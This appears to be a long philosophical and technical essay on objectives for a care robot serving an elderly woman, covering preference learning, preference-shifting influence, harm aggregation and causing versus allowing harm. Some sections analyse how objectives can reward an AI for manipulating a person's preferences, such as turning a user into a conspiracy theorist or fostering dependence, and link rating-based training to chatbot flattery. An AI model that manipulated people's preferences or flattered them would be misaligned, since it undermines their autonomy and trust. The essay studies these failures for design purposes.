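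The designer could let the woman cancel her instruction about the drinks on any morning, effective the next day, and make it lapse unless she renews it every six months. This works because the wish for a third drink usually passes overnight, but it works less well for the cup. If she agrees at 80 that the robot should withhold help, and finds at 85 that her knees hurt far more than she expected, her wish for help won't pass overnight, and it may be better informed than her original consent.

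Her original answer may also have been less settled than it sounded. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on people's moral preferences, points out that questioning people in a single session can miss changes that repeated sessions would reveal. A robot could ask her several times over a few months before treating an instruction as binding.

### Preferences over whole lives

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines should have no fixed objective of their own. His later summary, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, gives three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

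Russell means preferences over complete futures, not just over the next drink. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the book, compares this to watching films of possible lives from start to finish and choosing one. The woman would compare a life of painful exercises and visits to the neighbours with a life of comfort in the chair. Her ranking would determine how much pain at 80 is worth bearing to be able to walk at 90. But as the summary objects, nobody could picture all the lives open to her, so someone would have to decide which details to leave out.

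The robot has to learn her ranking from what she does and says. Suppose fetching the cup is worth 10 points if she wants to be waited on and −10 if she wants to stay independent, and leaving it is worth the reverse. Asking annoys her, which subtracts 1 point. If the robot assigns a 60 per cent probability to her wanting to be waited on, fetching the cup has an expected value of 2 points and asking first has an expected value of 9. Above 95 per cent, fetching the cup without asking has the higher expected value. A robot that reached that level in the first year might still be acting on the same estimate in the eighth.

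A person's preferences may change over time. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average over time. He also warns that a machine might gradually shape people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Averaging would not prevent this, because the average would include the preferences the machine had shaped.

In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) criticises Russell's model with the case of a patient who declines a painful treatment out of fear, although she knows it serves her overall good. Wright thinks a preference-satisfying machine might conclude that she "really" wants the treatment, and then force or manipulate her into it. If she strongly prefers not to be manipulated, the machine would at best treat her like a child refusing medicine. Wright argues from Kant that the machine should first respect her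 decision and then help her overcome her fear.

Russell's partial answer is that a machine uncertain about a person's preferences will generally defer to her and has no incentive to stop her from switching it off. But that protection weakens as the machine grows more confident, and Wright's patient has already made clear what she thinks is good for her. A designer who wants the robot to respect a refusal even when it is confident has to add a separate rule.

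Russell also considers withholding help on a much larger scale. Machines might stand back so that people have to exert themselves and stay vigorous. He worries that people will instead design machines that are "just a little more helpful" than they would otherwise be. The maker of a care robot would face the same temptation if customers preferred a rival robot that always fetched the cup.

### When the robot can change what she wants

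Carroll and colleagues model this influence directly. A standard model of a robot's decisions has states, actions and one fixed reward function. They add a variable θ for the person's *cognitive state*, which covers whatever affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. The robot's action can change both the state of the world s and θ:

$$(s_t,\theta_t,a_t)\;\longrightarrow\;(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1})$$

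Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same event can have a different score depending on which version of the person judges it. The designer has to choose whose judgement counts. The *real-time* objective uses the person's view at each moment, the *initial* objective uses her view at the start, and the *final* objective uses her view at the end to judge everything that came before:

$$U_{\text{real-time}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_t} \qquad U_{\text{initial}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_0} \qquad U_{\text{final}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$$

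In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates being shown them at −100 before he believes them and at 100 afterwards. Over a horizon (H) of three steps, the real-time objective adds his rating at each step and gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. This is higher than the total for leaving him alone, so the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

Suppose the woman, at 80, would rate each year of being waited on at −5 and each year of coaching at 4. After two years of being waited on, she comes to like it and rates it at 8 a year, and she would now rate coaching at −6. Both views rate a year with an inactive robot at 0. The ten-year totals are:

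| Plan | Judged by her view at 80 | Judged by her changed view | Judged by her view each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do everything for her | −50 | 80 | 54 |
| Coach her | 40 | −60 | 40 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the real-time objective, the robot chooses to do everything, by 54 to 40. With a horizon of six years or less, it would have chosen coaching, because there would have been too few good years to make up for the first two. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases with two views and an irreversible change. If the average reward after the change is higher than anything available without it, a long enough horizon makes the influence worthwhile. A designer who lengthens the horizon to catch slow harm can therefore also give the robot a reason to change what the person wants.

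A *myopic* objective, which covers only the next step, rules out slow plans to change a person, but it can still reward influence that brings an immediate gain. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. Similarly, a robot that fetches each cup for a person to please her today changes her without planning to.

The final objective also favours doing everything for her, because it scores all ten years by the preferences she ends up with, including the two years she hated. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate finished answers, and think it may help explain why chatbots flatter. The initial objective favours coaching, which seems right here. But if the robot had arrived when she was already used to being waited on, the initial objective would have led it to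 keep her in the chair, and to steer her back if she began to want to walk.

Using the earlier self's view can also make the later self miserable. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. The initial objective makes him a poet and keeps him one for as long as it runs, even though his later self rates each step at −10. A *privileged* objective, which uses whichever view the designer considers correct, can go wrong in the same way. It also requires the designer to know which view is correct.

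Two other objectives are based on how the person would have developed without the robot. *Natural shifts* evaluates each moment by the views she would have held then if the robot had done nothing. This avoids fixing her at 80, but it cannot count it as a gain if her views become better than those she would have formed anyway, and it can still reward influence, as in the poet's case. *Constrained real-time* allows only policies that leave her views to develop exactly as they would have without the robot. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only optimal policy under this objective is to do nothing.

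Their own proposal, *ParetoUD*, first requires every reachable version of the person to consider the policy at least as good as inaction:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta \,\Big|\, \pi_{\text{inaction}}\Big]\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

Among the policies that pass, the robot chooses one that can't be changed to benefit one version of her without making another worse off. In the table, being waited on fails by her view at 80 and coaching fails by her changed view, so the robot does nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no useful action passes, the designer should reconsider whether to build the system.

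None of these objectives can separate good influence from bad using the numbers alone. Suppose the first row of the table described a hearing aid, which she resents for two years and then enjoys. The numbers could be the same, but most people would be glad that the robot had persisted. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system has correct information about every version of the person and how she changes from one to another. A real robot would have the harder problem of learning this.

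### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this model by limiting influence instead of looking for the one view that should count. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. (Inaction always passes ParetoUD's first test, but ParetoUD rejects it if another policy also passes and at least one version of the person prefers that policy.) They also divide preferences into layers of short-term wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. Under this division, the third drink is a conflict between what the woman wants tonight and the kind of person she means to be.

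The system maximises an estimate of the person's wellbeing, subject to constraints. One constraint limits how much conflict between the layers may build up. On its own, it would allow a robot to end the conflict by talking a woman out of wanting to walk. Another constraint requires that the person would not, at the end, judge some readily available alternative to be much better. This constraint has the same weakness as the final objective, because a woman who has grown used to her chair may approve of how she got there.

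A limit on influence is therefore needed as well. Kanwal and Tran compare her expected preferences under the robot's policy, π, with those under a reference policy, π₀:

$$\Delta_t=d\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),\qquad \Delta_t\le\delta_{\max},\qquad \sum_t\Delta_t\le B$$

Here d is a measure of distance, δ_max caps the gap at any time, and B caps the sum of the gaps. The paper describes δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula caps the total gap by time t, which catches slow drift better than a speed limit would. If the robot moves her preferences by 0.01 a month and δ_max is 0.05, it has to stop after five months.

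They leave open the size of these limits and the choice of π₀. They also concede that a comparison with no intervention fails for addiction, where leaving a person's preferences alone may preserve the problem. If the woman depends on alcohol, a rule that protects her existing preferences would protect the craving. A further constraint, that the robot should not make her factual beliefs less accurate, is easier to accept. It would forbid the robot from telling her that rest will strengthen her legs, but would allow the robot to fetch the cup in silence.

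Researchers disagree about whether the silent robot wrongs her. *Inauthentic Value Shifts* argues that AI systems can alienate people from their identity by shifting their values, and that designers need to account for this. It replies to Aboodi, who argues that such shifts are a problem only when they result from manipulation. On Aboodi's view, a robot that changed her values only by being useful would have done nothing wrong in this respect. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a population, whose shared values may also change.

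### Reminding, insisting and reporting

The first robots programmed to make such choices dealt with medication. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Anderson, a philosopher, described in Scientific American a robot that uses an ethical principle to decide how often to remind a patient to take medicine. It weighs the good the medicine would do and the harm of missing it against respect for the patient's autonomy. As the harm from a refusal gets closer, the balance shifts from leaving the patient alone to reminding her again, and then to notifying someone. According to AZoRobotics, the robot, a small humanoid called Nao, might insist if the patient could not do without the medicine, or might report the refusal to a human overseer.

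By 2017, the Andersons were scoring six possible actions against seven duties. In one example, when a reminder is due, reminding the patient scores 1 for honouring commitments and 0 for respecting autonomy. Warning her scores −1 for autonomy and notifying an overseer scores −2, so the robot reminds her. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, ran the approach in simulation and on a real robot.

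One of the seven duties was to prevent immobility, and the robot could detect when a patient had been still for too long. But a woman who walks slightly less each month might never be still long enough for the robot to detect a problem. Exercise is also a harder case than medication, because a doctor can say how much harm a missed dose would do and how soon, but no single missed walk has a deadline after which the robot should call her daughter.

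Current companion robots have similar functions. ElliQ, a talking device that looks like a desk lamp, can keep track of a user's medicines and notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell, according to *Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026). *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) compares systems that ask for confirmation, systems that act but let the user undo the action, and systems that act fully automatically. An undo button would suit a robot that schedules the woman's exercises, but it wouldn't help if the robot had already told her daughter about the drinks.

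*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) reports that residents, relatives and care staff all put residents' autonomy ahead of care when the two conflicted. One relative said of therapy that a robot "should motivate but not decide". That standard would allow the robot to nag within limits, but not to refuse the drink or withhold the cup against her wishes.

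Caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) rated robots that help patients into bed less favourably than other types. They often associated these robots with greater autonomy and dignity for patients, but saw them as particularly risky. The care-home study found one case in which safety came first, when some residents wanted to go back to their rooms without the robot and staff worried that they would not be able to find them afterwards. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* encourages designers to look for ways to keep residents safe without making them feel less independent. A robot could let a resident walk back alone and alert staff when she arrived, although it would then have to track her.

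## Weighing harm to one person against harm to others

When the robot nags, refuses or withholds, it acts as if only the woman has something to lose. Her daughter, who is 52 when the robot arrives, has a full-time job and helps before and after work. The mother can keep walking to the kitchen only if someone walks beside her, and on most evenings that is the daughter. An objective that covers both women needs an *aggregation* rule, which combines harms to different people into one score.

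The obvious rule is to add up the harms to each person. This treats everyone alike and makes five broken hips five times as bad as one. It also assumes that a harm of 1 to one person matters as much as a harm of 1 to another, as Beckers and colleagues point out. Even when that is true, adding harms gives some answers that few people would accept.

### Five patients and a passer-by

Billy, who is healthy, is walking past a hospital where five patients each need a different organ to survive: a heart, a liver, a kidney, a lung and a pancreas. An agent that maximises total utility would kidnap Billy and give them his organs, because five lives are worth more than one.

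Beckers and colleagues answer with the default utility from their definition of individual harm. They argue that if the default is for Billy and the patients to continue in their current state of health, taking Billy's organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. Adding up harms instead of utilities therefore protects Billy.

This works only if the patients' default is dying without a transplant. In the example of the two treatments, the same researchers used being cured as the default because effective treatments existed. With that default here, the five deaths from leaving Billy alone would count as harm, and adding up the harms would again favour kidnapping him. The formula therefore protects Billy only if the modeller has already decided that the patients are not entitled to his organs.

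The objective of Richens and colleagues subtracts λ times the harm from total utility. If a life is worth 1 and doing nothing is the default, leaving Billy alone scores 1 and taking his organs scores 5 − λ, so leaving him alone scores higher if λ is above 4. But even with λ at 100, taking his organs would score higher if they could save 102 people.

### One death and five million headaches

Addition also implies that enough small harms outweigh a death. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that most people are committed to this, whatever they say. He begins with three judgements:

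1. One premature death is worse than any number of people having a moderate headache for a day.
2. Five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying is worse than one death.
3. Five million people each having the headache is worse than each of them running that risk.

The headaches are therefore worse than the risks, the risks are worse than the death, and the death is worse than the headaches. Norcross breaks this circle by denying that the death is worse than the headaches. The judgement that the risks are worse than the death is easy to defend, because the risks kill five people on average. The judgement that the headaches are worse than the risks fits how people behave, since they accept the risk of driving to the shops for headache pills.

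Beckers and colleagues reply that the circle contains two different risks. Norcross supports the third judgement with a story about people driving to buy medicine, and the second with a story about a city exposed to poisonous gas. People know from experience that driving hardly ever kills anyone, so they treat the risk as zero. The gas is new and frightening, so they treat its risk as larger than it is. To represent this, Beckers and colleagues replace each probability with a weighted one:

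$$\text{weighted harm}=\sum_u w(\Pr(u))\,h(u)$$

Here u is a possible set of circumstances, h(u) is the harm to the person in those circumstances, and w is a function that raises or lowers probabilities. If w is close to zero for the drive and large for the gas, the three judgements no longer form a cycle.

Behavioural economists had studied probability weighting for decades before anyone applied it to such policies. Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, used it to suggest why governments prefer some ways of sharing out a fixed amount of harm. They assume that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. One standard curve is

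$$w(p)=e^{-(-\ln p)^{k}},\qquad 0<k<1$$

Suppose exactly one person in a group must suffer a harm, and everyone at risk has an equal chance of being that person. With k = 0.5, the sum of the weighted probabilities is:

| People at risk | Chance for each | Perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.87 |
| 3 | 33% | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1% | 11.7 |

The expected harm is the same in every row. Heidari and colleagues prove that, for every value of k between 0 and 1, perceived harm is lowest when two people each face a 50 per cent risk. They find the same pattern in machines that some American states used for lethal injections. Two people threw switches at the same time, and a computer chose at random which set of syringes to use and then erased the record. Each executioner had an even chance of having killed the prisoner, and neither could find out whether they had.

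Probability weighting plausibly explains why people hold all three of Norcross's judgements, but it is much weaker as a guide for a robot. Heidari and colleagues call their analysis purely interpretive and recommend no policy. A robot that minimised perceived harm among 100 care-home residents would pick two of them and toss a coin to decide which one is harmed, instead of giving all 100 an equal and much smaller risk.

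An example from Beckers and colleagues shows how ignoring small risks can lead to more deaths. A driverless car has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash per trip at the speed limit, and half that at 80 per cent of the limit. They set the utility of a fast trip at 1, a slower one at 0.9 and a fatal crash at −1,000,000. With a default utility of 1, the expected harm is about 1 at the speed limit and 0.6 at the lower speed. Most people in the example still want the faster car, and the formula gives the same ranking once w maps a chance of one in two million to zero. Over a billion trips, the faster cars would kill about 500 more people.

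Beckers and colleagues know that weighting probabilities can mislead. They cite Gerd Gigerenzer's finding that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 2001, and that deaths rose as a result. But they suspect that ignoring some familiar risks reflects a real preference, because people value being able to drive to the pharmacy and don't value living near a gas factory. If so, the designer could count the freedom to drive as a benefit without weighting the probabilities.

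### A penalty for singling out a group

Adding up harm also ignores who suffers it. Beckers and colleagues sketch a *collective* model in which the designer lists the groups that a policy must not harm disproportionately. The model adds up the harm to each individual, and then adds a penalty α if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the average for everyone by β:

$$H=\sum_{a\in A}h_a+\alpha\cdot\mathbf 1\big[\,\bar h_G-\bar h_A\ge\beta\ \text{ for some } G\in\mathcal G\,\big]$$

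A is the set of all the people, 𝒢 is the list of groups, and the bars mark averages. The bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 if false.

Suppose a robot serves ten care-home residents, two of whom live on the top floor. It can share delays equally, which does 1 point of harm to each resident, or skip the top floor, which does 4 points of harm to each of the two residents there and none to the others. The total harm is 10 points if it shares the delays and 8 if it skips the top floor, so a robot that minimises total harm would skip the top floor.

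Suppose β is 2 and α is 5. If the list includes top-floor residents, their average of 4 exceeds the overall average of 0.8 by 3.2. Skipping them then scores 13, so the robot shares the delays. If the list contains only men and women, and there are five of each with one of each upstairs, both groups average 0.8, so there is no penalty and the robot skips the top floor. Whoever draws up the list therefore decides the outcome, and a manager who thinks of discrimination only in terms of sex would see nothing wrong.

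Beckers and colleagues suggest that the list could include every set of up to five people. Most of that list would be redundant, because a group's average harm can't exceed the harm to its worst-affected member. Once each individual is on the list, the test is whether anyone's expected harm is far above average. In a large population, almost every policy will fail that test, because there will be someone who lives beside the new road or is allergic to the vaccine. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that when every policy fails, the model goes back to comparing sums.

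They also suggest making α large, so that a policy that spares every listed group always beats one that doesn't. But the robot can then improve its score by harming more people. Suppose α is 100 and a broken lift forces the robot to skip the top floor, giving a score of 108. If the robot also gives each of the other eight residents 2 points of pointless delay, the total harm is 24 and the overall average is 2.4. The top floor is now only 1.6 above average, so the penalty disappears. The score falls from 108 to 24, although eight people are worse off and nobody is better off.

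### Whether the numbers count

Philosophers have three main views on how the number of people should affect such choices. *Full aggregation* adds up every harm, however small. The main objection, which Norcross set out to answer, is that it would let a person die to spare enough people a headache. Defenders of full aggregation point out that societies already accept a few deaths in exchange for many small conveniences, as they do with roads.

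John Taurek took the opposite view in "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977). He imagines a drug that can save either David, who needs all of it, or five strangers who each need a fifth. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance, and he would do the same for one person against fifty. He argues partly that someone is allowed to save a friend instead of five strangers, which would be hard to explain if everyone had a duty to save the larger number.

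Parfit (1978) objects in *Innumerate Ethics* that this permission is personal. David may put his own life first, but it does not follow that a stranger may put David's life first. If it did, a stranger would have no duty to relieve one person's agony before another's minor pain, since the person in minor pain may also care more about his own pain. A care robot is in the stranger's position, unless its designer makes it partial to its owner. Lawlor argues in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* that no one has to choose between counting numbers and giving equal chances.

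Under *limited aggregation*, the number of people harmed matters only when the harms are close enough in size. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) gives each person who could benefit a claim, which is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The agent then satisfies the largest total of the claims that count.

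Voorhoeve's test for "strong enough" is whether a person could permissibly put her own claim first. Someone about to lose the use of her legs may save them rather than a stranger's life, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, 64 per cent gave this pair of answers. Another 31 per cent would save the life in both cases, and about 5 per cent thought that enough headaches could outweigh a death. Voorhoeve notes that the sample over-represents people interested in the question.

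The main objection is that limited aggregation gives inconsistent rankings. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, describes a choice between saving one life, preventing 100 serious injuries and preventing a million headaches. On her assumptions about which claims count, the injuries outweigh the life and the headaches outweigh the injuries, but the life outweighs the headaches. Under Voorhoeve's rule for three options, the headaches don't count because a life is at stake, so the rule selects preventing the injuries. If saving the life is no longer an option, the rule selects preventing the headaches, even though it had not selected saving the life.

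Combining decisions causes similar trouble. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart, 2025) describes a hospital that first chooses between saving one dying patient and saving five who will each lose a limb. It then chooses between 100 patients facing paraplegia and 1,000 who will each lose a finger. Hart stipulates that four of the lesser harms equal one of the greater in each pair, so the hospital saves the limbs and then the fingers. But if the hospital had to save either both of those groups or both of the others, Hart argues that it should save the dying patient and the 100 facing paraplegia.

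Hart shows that every version of limited aggregation has this problem, but thinks the view survives it. A death on one side can change whether lost fingers on the other side count, much as a footballer's value depends on his team-mates. That defence may be enough for a philosopher, but an engineer still has to decide whether the robot makes its choices one at a time or all together.

### A thousand days of small risks

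Suppose a cleaning robot has a 1-in-1,000 chance each day of knocking someone over. On one route it passes the same resident every day for 1,000 days, and on another it passes a different person each day. The resident on the first route has a 63 per cent chance of at least one fall, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. Each of the 1,000 people on the second route has a 0.1 per cent chance of a fall.

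The expected number of falls is one on either route. Each day also looks the same, because one person faces a risk of 1 in 1,000. An objective that scores days separately therefore has no way to prefer the second route. (If the accidents were fatal and the robot stopped after the first death on the first route, that route would even cause fewer deaths on average, 0.63 instead of 1, because a person can die only once.)

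The collective model can distinguish the routes if it covers the whole period and lists individuals. If a fall counts as 1 point of harm, the resident's expected harm over 1,000 days is 1 on the first route, and the average among the 1,000 people is 0.001. The gap is 0.999, so any β below that triggers the penalty. If the model restarts every morning, the gap never exceeds 0.001, so a β of 0.5 does not trigger the penalty.

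Probability weighting gives contradictory results depending on how the designer applies it. With the curve used earlier, a chance of 1 in 1,000 has a weight of 0.072. If the designer weights each day's risk and then adds, both routes have a perceived harm of 72. If he instead weights each person's chance of at least one fall over the whole period, the perceived harm drops to 0.51 for the first route but stays at 72 for the second, so the robot should keep passing the same resident. If he ignores small risks instead of inflating them, the daily method gives a total of zero for both routes, but under the whole-period method only the second route looks safe.

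Whether concentrating the risk is wrong in itself is disputable. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, thinks the reason to avoid it is only a tie-breaker between otherwise equally good options. He would save ten million people from a one-in-a-million risk of death before saving one person from a risk of one half, because ten expected deaths outweigh half an expected death. Here the expected falls are equal, so even a tie-breaker is enough to favour the second route.

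Repeated risks also underlie an argument against limited aggregation in Horton (2020), *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*. In Wu's (2021) retelling, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, you walk down a corridor with a vast number of buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives another person a ticket in a lottery whose winner dies. The lottery has one ticket for each button. Pressing one button seems fine, since people run such risks whenever they drive to fetch someone an aspirin. But pressing them all kills one person to cure headaches, which limited aggregation forbids.

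Wu replies that a series of permissible steps can add up to something impermissible, and that a series of duties can add up to something that is not a duty. Suppose a person in great pain could spare 100 people an hour of such pain by suffering for one more second. Wu thinks she should do it, however long she has already suffered, but that morality does not require her to suffer for decades, however many people this would spare an hour of pain. Lazar wants a principle that gives the same verdict on a single risk and on a series of such risks. He accepts that a society may plant trees beside its roads for their beauty, although in the long run one of them will probably contribute to a death.

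A limited-aggregation robot would also have to measure claims over the right period. Suppose it works on a ward with one long-stay patient and many others who stay for a night. Each evening it can either walk with the long-stay patient, who otherwise permanently loses 0.01 points of mobility, or soothe a newcomer's headache, which is worth 1 point. If the robot compares claims one evening at a time, the long-stay patient's claim is always too small to count, so the robot always treats the headache. After ten years she has lost 36.5 points and can no longer walk.

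Judged over the decade, her claim is to keep the ability to walk, and each of the other people's claims is to avoid one headache. If a headache is too minor to count against the loss of walking, the robot should have helped her every evening. Over either period, simple addition would favour preventing the headaches, by 3,650 points to 36.5. Limited aggregation stops small harms to different people from adding up, but it gives no reason to stop small harms to one person from doing so.

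### Age and past harm

If the objective keeps a record of each person's losses, it could give priority to whoever has already lost the most. Suppose the mother has lost 40 points since the robot arrived and the daughter 10, and tonight one of them must lose 5 more. A designer might multiply each new loss by 1 plus a hundredth of the person's past losses. The loss would then count as 7 for the mother and 5.5 for the daughter, so the robot would spare the mother.

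*Lifetime egalitarianism*, the view that equality matters between whole lives, might favour the daughter instead. The mother has had 80 years, most of them good, and the daughter has had 52. The robot's record would also be a poor guide to either life, because it begins on the day the robot arrived. If the daughter spent her thirties nursing her father, the record would not include that.

In "Equality and Time" (1989), Dennis McKerlie objects to the whole-life view. He considers a society in which some people live much better than others but later change places with them. Their lives are equally good overall, but the inequality at each moment still seems objectionable. Similarly, an old woman's happy youth is a weak reason to leave her in pain now.

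Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel (2009) gave age a formal role in their *complete lives* system for allocating scarce medical treatment. The system combines priority for younger people with prognosis, the number of lives saved and lotteries, and in some emergencies it also considers a person's usefulness to others. Priority is highest between roughly 15 and 40, and lower for infants and old people. They argue that this differs from discrimination by race or sex because everyone who lives long enough passes through each age.

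Their curve would put the daughter ahead of her mother for a donated organ. But they designed the system for treatments that decide who lives, and the robot is deciding who gets an evening's rest and who keeps her strength. A long life is a reason to offer the next organ to someone younger, but it does little to explain why an 80-year-old's remaining years should be worse than they need to be. Past harm matters more clearly if the robot caused it, because the mother could then be owed something to make up for it, whatever her age.

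### Machines that had to choose

In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu described an early robot they had built that had to choose which of two people to save. Small wheeled robots stood in for the people and rolled towards a danger zone that represented a hole. The rescuer robot simulated the results of its possible actions and drove into the path of anyone about to fall in. It did well when it had one person to save, but with two it failed to save either in 14 of 33 trials.

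The rescuer robot recalculated its best action about twice a second. When both people were in similar danger, a small change in position could reverse the ranking of its options, so the robot turned back and forth until it was too late. Addition had given the options nearly equal scores, and nothing in the program made the robot finish a rescue it had started. In 2019, Paul Bremner, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Winfield continued this line of research by putting the ethical rules in a separate module that developers could inspect and formally verify.

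In 2023, Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp published *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*. Their planner estimates each road user's risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by its likely severity. Its cost function combines the total risk, the differences between people's risks and the position of the worst-off person. It also accounts for who is responsible for the danger and sets a maximum acceptable risk. They tested it in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes. In 2025, Dianzhao Li and Ostap Okhrin used reinforcement learning to train a driving policy with a cost based on collision probability and severity.

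A function of this kind can favor a path with slightly more total risk if that avoids putting most of the risk on one cyclist. But it compares the risks of possible paths only over the next few seconds. If the same cyclist meets the car at the same junction every morning, the planner has no record of the risks she faced on previous mornings.

### The mother and the daughter

Suppose the designer has chosen a baseline and estimates the harm to each woman over a year under three plans. In the third, the daughter helps every other week, which benefits her mother's legs less and still keeps the daughter from working full hours.

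| Plan | Mother | Daughter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot does everything | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| The daughter walks with her mother every evening | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| The daughter helps every other week | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Adding up the harm to both women favours letting the robot do everything, but minimising the harm to the worse-affected woman favours alternate weeks, because then neither loses more than 4 points.

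In the collective model, let β be 2 and α be 3. If the list of protected people includes only the mother, as the robot's client, doing everything scores 9 because her harm is 3 above the average. Walking every evening scores 7 and wins. If the list also includes the daughter, walking every evening scores 10 because her harm is 2.5 above the average, and alternate weeks win with 8. How the daughter spends her evenings therefore depends on whether the company that sold the robot thought of her as someone it could harm.

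Limited aggregation changes little here because the mother's 5 points and the daughter's 6 are close enough for both to count. Between the first two plans, the daughter's claim is stronger unless the mother's worse condition adds more than a fifth to the weight of her claim. A single coin toss between those plans would give each woman an equal chance, but a weekly toss would come close to the third plan, which has the highest total harm.

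The daughter may also want to give up her evenings. Lazar holds that a claim belongs to the person whose interests are at stake, who can waive it, so the robot need not protect her from every walk she chooses to take. But she will probably make that choice one evening at a time, when she is giving up little and her mother is waiting. Each evening may be reasonable to ask of her, like the extra seconds of pain in Wu's example, although ten years of them would not be. The robot could show her the running total every few months and ask whether she wants to go on.

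## Causing, allowing and preventing harm far into the future

Over ten years, the robot affects the mother and daughter it sees every day, and also people it never meets, such as a later tenant who sits under a shelf it put up badly. A designer can forbid the robot to cause harm or to allow it, or give the robot credit for preventing it. When a robot carries a cup across a room, all three lead to much the same behaviour, since the robot stops before it hits anyone. Over a long horizon, a ban on causing harm can rule out almost every action, a ban on allowing harm can demand more help than any robot could give, and credit for preventing harm can reward a robot for creating dangers that it then removes.

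### Causing harm and allowing it

Most people think it is worse to push someone into a river than to fail to pull her out. Many philosophers agree that we have a stronger reason not to cause a harm than not to allow an equal one. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) borrow a case from Philippa Foot in which a driver is hurrying to save five people from the incoming tide. The only quick route is a narrow path, and a woman walking on it cannot get out of the way in time. Most people think the driver must not run her over, even though the five will then drown.

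Asimov's First Law forbids both options, because running the woman over injures her and stopping allows five people to come to harm. If the designer breaks the tie by counting all deaths equally, the robot runs her over.

The law's inaction clause also has no natural limit. It might require a care robot only to catch the woman if she trips in the next minute. But over ten years, the robot could spend its 29,200 working hours on other people, and at almost any moment somebody needs help more than she does, so each cup it brings her counts as a failure to help someone else. Restricting the clause to her household would solve that problem, but the robot would still have to override many of her choices.

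A ban on causing harm leaves the robot more freedom, but the designer needs a way to tell when the robot causes harm. Checking whether the robot moved is unreliable, because it can also cause harm by staying still. In a case from Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws one person on top of another, who will suffocate unless he gets off her. If he lies still, he does not merely allow her to die. A heavy robot that fell on the woman could likewise kill her by lying still. The woman's slow decline is harder to classify. The robot acts each time it fetches the cup, but the damage comes from the walks she didn't take, which the robot only failed to encourage.

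### Where a robot's responsibility ends

Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, argue that robots in health care have to follow the medical principle of doing no harm, because a doctor or nurse cannot escape that duty by handing a task to a machine. The principle covers only harm within a robot's *sphere of responsibility*, which depends on its task, abilities and surroundings. An eldercare robot that cannot climb stairs is not responsible for preventing an accident on the floor above. But if it can detect the accident, it may be responsible for calling an ambulance.

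The sphere can include failures to act. If a surgical robot leaves a sponge inside a patient and she gets an infection, Hutler and colleagues say the robot caused the harm, because removing the sponge was part of a task it had begun. They also think a robot may have to stop a young child from swallowing a small object. However, it may not be responsible for harm from a competent adult's risky behaviour, because people should be able to make their own decisions and take responsibility for them.

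If the woman climbs on a chair to change a light bulb, her fall may therefore be outside the robot's sphere. Her decline is less clear, because the robot supplied the help that weakened her, even though she asked for it. Her competence can also change, so a robot that respects her choices at 80 would have to notice if, by 89, dementia had made her unable to understand her choices.

Hutler and colleagues limit the sphere to what is reasonably foreseeable, but they set no time limit. They cite a 1928 American case in which a railway worker dropped an unmarked box of fireworks and the explosion startled a woman, who fell. The court held that the railway was not liable. That harm was immediate but hard to foresee, whereas muscle loss from years of sitting develops slowly but a physiotherapist could predict it. A designer who ended the robot's responsibility after a year would exclude this kind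 of harm, which the long horizon was meant to include.

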